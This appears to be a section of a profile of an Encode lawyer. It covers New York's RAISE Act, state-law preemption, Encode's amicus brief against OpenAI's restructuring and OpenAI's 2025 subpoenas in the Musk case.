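The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. It was stricter in some ways, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Billen seems to have led Encode's work on the RAISE Act. He spoke for the group in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* when the bill passed, and the team page credits him with helping to advance it. Calvin's clearest public connection to the act is the Harvard talk, where he was to discuss it as part of Encode's policy work. He may have done more as head of state affairs, but the evidence is too weak to call RAISE one of his achievements.

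Industry groups wanted the RAISE Act vetoed. The trade association NetChoice argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the bill would punish developers for crimes committed by users, and that forcing companies to publish statements raised First Amendment problems. The First Amendment objection could also apply to SB 53.

Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, cited two people who had seen the draft and reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with California's. She signed the act on 19 December 2025. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the law because it largely matched California's, so companies would know what to expect in both states. However, the New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the act kept the bill's short deadline for reporting incidents, though it softened other wording in companies' favor.

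Calvin had argued in 2024 that one large state could set terms for the whole industry. What happened in New York supports his argument, but awkwardly for Encode, because Hochul used SB 53 as a ready-made text to weaken a stronger bill.

### Federal preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered preempting state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium. Encode organised five open letters against it in six weeks, signed by more than 150 organisations and 850 parents, and the Senate dropped the measure. Encode credits Gandhi and Billen with the campaign. Calvin's documented role is again as a speaker, at his Harvard talk, where preemption was also on the programme.

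Calvin would prefer federal rules, but a moratorium would have removed the state rules and put nothing in their place. Encode has backed preemption where a broader law applies instead. SB 53, which Encode backed, bars Californian cities and counties from making new rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 warning states that they risked a lawsuit if they regulated AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the threat depends on whether the courts accept the government's arguments, which the New York Law Journal called an open question.

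## What has Calvin done as general counsel in Encode's dispute with OpenAI?

Encode opposed OpenAI's plan to change its corporate form months before the two organizations disagreed over SB 53. Calvin spoke for Encode on the plan, received a subpoena from OpenAI in August 2025, and made the dispute public that October.

### The restructuring and Encode's objection

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise money, it later created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. On 26 December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to move control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. It wanted a structure that would attract more investment because AI was getting more expensive to develop.

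Encode's objection was mainly about directors' duties. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) explained that under Delaware law, a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and they owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. If a model looked profitable but risky, a charity's board would have to put its mission first, while the new company's board could defend a release as a reasonable balance. Encode slightly overstated its case when it claimed that OpenAI's duty to humanity would "evaporate", since directors would still have to weigh the public benefit, though only stockholders could sue them for failing to.

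Encode also pointed to two safeguards. The first was a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) before OpenAI did. Encode asked how a company that owed investors a return could legally do that. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity if safety required it, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described in a 2022 text message.

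The last argument was that control over such a technology is a charitable asset that no buyer could pay enough for. This depends on accepting OpenAI's own forecasts. Someone who expects OpenAI to become an ordinary large software company would say that control of it has a price. The argument about directors' duties is better because it doesn't depend on any forecast.

### The amicus brief

Encode made this argument in an amicus ("friend of the court") brief, which lets an outsider offer a judge arguments or information without becoming a party to the case. The judge decides whether to accept the brief. Encode's brief concerned a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its mission. Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep things as they were until trial.

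The court stamped the filing 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI's announcement, although Encode's press release, dated two days later, gives the filing date as "today". The brief supported only the part of Musk's motion that sought to stop the restructuring. It argued only that an injunction would serve the public interest, which is one of the factors a judge weighs in deciding whether to grant one.

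Four lawyers from the Los Angeles firm Raines Feldman Littrell appear on Encode's brief, and one of them, Tyler Whitmer, signed it for Encode. Calvin did not sign it. As general counsel he was responsible for what Encode filed, but no public document shows how much of the argument was his own. His public role was in the press release, where Encode (2024) quoted him as saying that the public interest required OpenAI to "keep their word". The release listed both of his Encode titles, so he had joined by the end of 2024.

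Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Law360, a legal news service, lists Microsoft's formal opposition among the case documents. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief anyway, along with one from Delaware's attorney general. She later refused to accept a brief from former OpenAI employees, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

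In March 2025 she denied the injunction. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her finding that it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, so Musk had not shown he was likely to win. But she thought the public interest, and the harm an unlawful conversion could do, probably justified an early trial on that claim. Encode had made a similar argument, though nothing shows that its brief persuaded her.

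### The subpoenas of August 2025

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in the Musk case in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin. SB 53 was then before the legislature. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's home in Washington as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that he was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

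In an American federal lawsuit, a party's lawyer can subpoena documents from someone outside the case without asking a judge first. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden. The recipient usually has 14 days to object in writing. If it objects, it can withhold the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. It can also ask a court to quash the subpoena, which costs more than objecting.

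OpenAI's subpoena to Meta in the same case followed this process. Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI served it on 18 June and Meta objected on 2 July. The two sides conferred four times before OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply.

An advocacy group can also object under the First Amendment right to associate. Zvi cited two cases on this right in *OpenAI #15*, a long and hostile commentary on the episode. In *Perry*, a federal appeals court protected a ballot campaign's internal discussions of strategy. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. *Perry* would fit Encode's internal planning on SB 53 better than its emails to legislators, because the court limited its holding to internal messages. Calvin's job raised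 another problem, since some of his files would have been confidential legal advice to Encode.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the list of demands, and Zvi transcribed it. The text distinguishes "You" from "ENCODE", so it is probably the subpoena addressed to Calvin.

| No. | Subject of the documents | Whose involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founding of Encode | Musk and his associates |
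| 2 | Encode's advocacy concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | The same |
| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments to Calvin or Encode | Musk and his associates |
| 5 | Encode's funding, with names, amounts and dates | Every funder |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | Anyone |
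| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Anyone |
| 8 | An open letter to OpenAI | Musk and his associates |
| 9 | The February 2025 offer for OpenAI, or any other bid | Any bidder |

Meta had written to California's attorney general to oppose the restructuring, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and Musk had approached Zuckerberg about joining his bid. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is probably on the list because Musk was an early donor.

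Encode objected and produced nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. These accounts are consistent, because Calvin has always said there were no dealings with Musk to document. Encode's lawyers worked for free, and Calvin told Field this had saved the group thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

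### From the first report to Calvin's thread

The San Francisco Standard first reported the story in September. According to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, the subpoena sought evidence of links to Musk and Zuckerberg, and Calvin said none existed. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the Standard that the company wanted to know which of its critics' funders held stakes in competitors. Those might include Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, both investors in Anthropic. OpenAI's interest in Anthropic's investors is hard to connect to Musk's lawsuit.

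Calvin said OpenAI's leaders were in a "paranoid bubble". He said Musk and Meta really were attacking them, but they now saw those enemies everywhere. He admitted that if OpenAI's aim was to make Encode's work harder, it had partly succeeded. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* describes an odder case from the same report, in which OpenAI pursued a New York test-preparation teacher whose home belonged to a company called Tesla Place. The teacher said the name came from a street he used to live on.

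On 10 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Calvin disclosed in a thread on X that OpenAI had also asked for all his private communications about the bill. Early coverage had made the demands sound as though they concerned only rival billionaires. Calvin accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them. He wrote that Encode was not funded by Musk and had never spoken to him.

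Calvin conceded that a subpoena sent to Encode's office, asking about its funders and any contact with Musk, might have been in good faith. He objected to OpenAI going to his home for messages he had exchanged with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

He also wrote that he used OpenAI's products, that its safety research was "worthy of genuine praise", and that many of its employees cared about doing good. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

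### Kwon's reply

Kwon answered the same day. He wrote that Encode had been quick to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He described subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts and said they accused nobody. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards.

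OpenAI did have a legal reason to ask about Musk. It had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassing it for years with baseless lawsuits and public attacks. In August 2025 the judge ruled that Musk had to face them, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, that could have been evidence of harassment. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, conceded this, provided the requests were narrow and had some basis. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was more doubtful and told Field that the relevance was "really hard" to see.

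Kwon was also right that Encode's funding was not fully public. The brief stated that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. Page thought this had already answered the question of who funds Encode, but the statement covers only money given for the brief.

The seventh request is much harder for Kwon to explain. It asks for all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, "including" any that show Musk's involvement. Musk's involvement is only one example of what the request covers, so it also applied to messages that had nothing to do with him. The sixth request has the same problem, and OpenAI had little need to get information about its own governance from Encode. Calvin's description of the demand was therefore fair. The seventh request covers anything he had written about the bill to legislators, students or former employees, although it does not mention those groups.

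Kwon said that "all" is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then negotiate down. Lawyers do negotiate this way, but by Calvin's account OpenAI never answered the objection, so the language was never narrowed. Even a first draft also has to start from something relevant to the case.

He was more convincing about the deputy, saying that deputies often serve papers as a side job and that this one had called ahead to arrange a time. Calvin had told the Standard about several days of strange calls, which may well have come from the server. The visit must have been alarming, but it is weak evidence of a plan to frighten Calvin.

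Whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone is a separate question from whether it asked for too much. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have failed to supervise aggressive outside lawyers. That explanation fits fairly well with the company's decision not to pursue the documents in court, but not with Kwon's reply, in which he defended the requests when he could have blamed the lawyers. The wording of the requests shows that OpenAI used the Musk case to ask about an unrelated bill, but not why it did so.

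### Other critics and OpenAI's own staff

At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, also received a subpoena in his own name. Neither he nor the group had taken part in the Musk case. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

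Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the change. He later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached refused, at least one of them because of the dispute.

His case weakens Kwon's first explanation, which relied on Encode's brief. Page listed three subpoenaed groups that had filed no brief and noted that, like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon then said these groups had backed Musk's opposition to it, which raised the same questions about funding and coordination. By that reasoning, anyone who campaigned against the restructuring could expect a subpoena.

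Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company and thought OpenAI should take part in debates over bills like SB 53, but he said it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work and condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

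Calvin responded to Kwon mostly by reposting other people's rebuttals. One was from Jeremy Howard, the opponent of SB 1047 whom Calvin had said he respected. Howard wrote that the published requests did not support Kwon's account of them.

### Rulings, the new structure and the Musk trial

Calvin's thread mentioned that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI over its demands for documents. The criticism supports his general point about overreach, but the ruling did not decide whether he had to hand anything over. In July 2025 the court had treated Musk's bid for OpenAI as relevant to the first phase of the case, so the company had some basis for asking Encode about the bid in early August. By the end of that month the magistrate had blocked further demands about the bid and Meta's role in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Field quotes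 a judge's concern at how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening".

There is no known ruling on the subpoenas to Encode and Calvin. Kwon said on 10 October that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month, with Microsoft holding 27% of the new company, Fortune (2026) reported. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake and keeps formal authority over the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. On paper, this is better for Encode than the plan it opposed in court, which would have moved control out of the nonprofit. But the boards of the foundation and the company largely overlap, so the foundation may rarely overrule the business.

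Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained that the jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.
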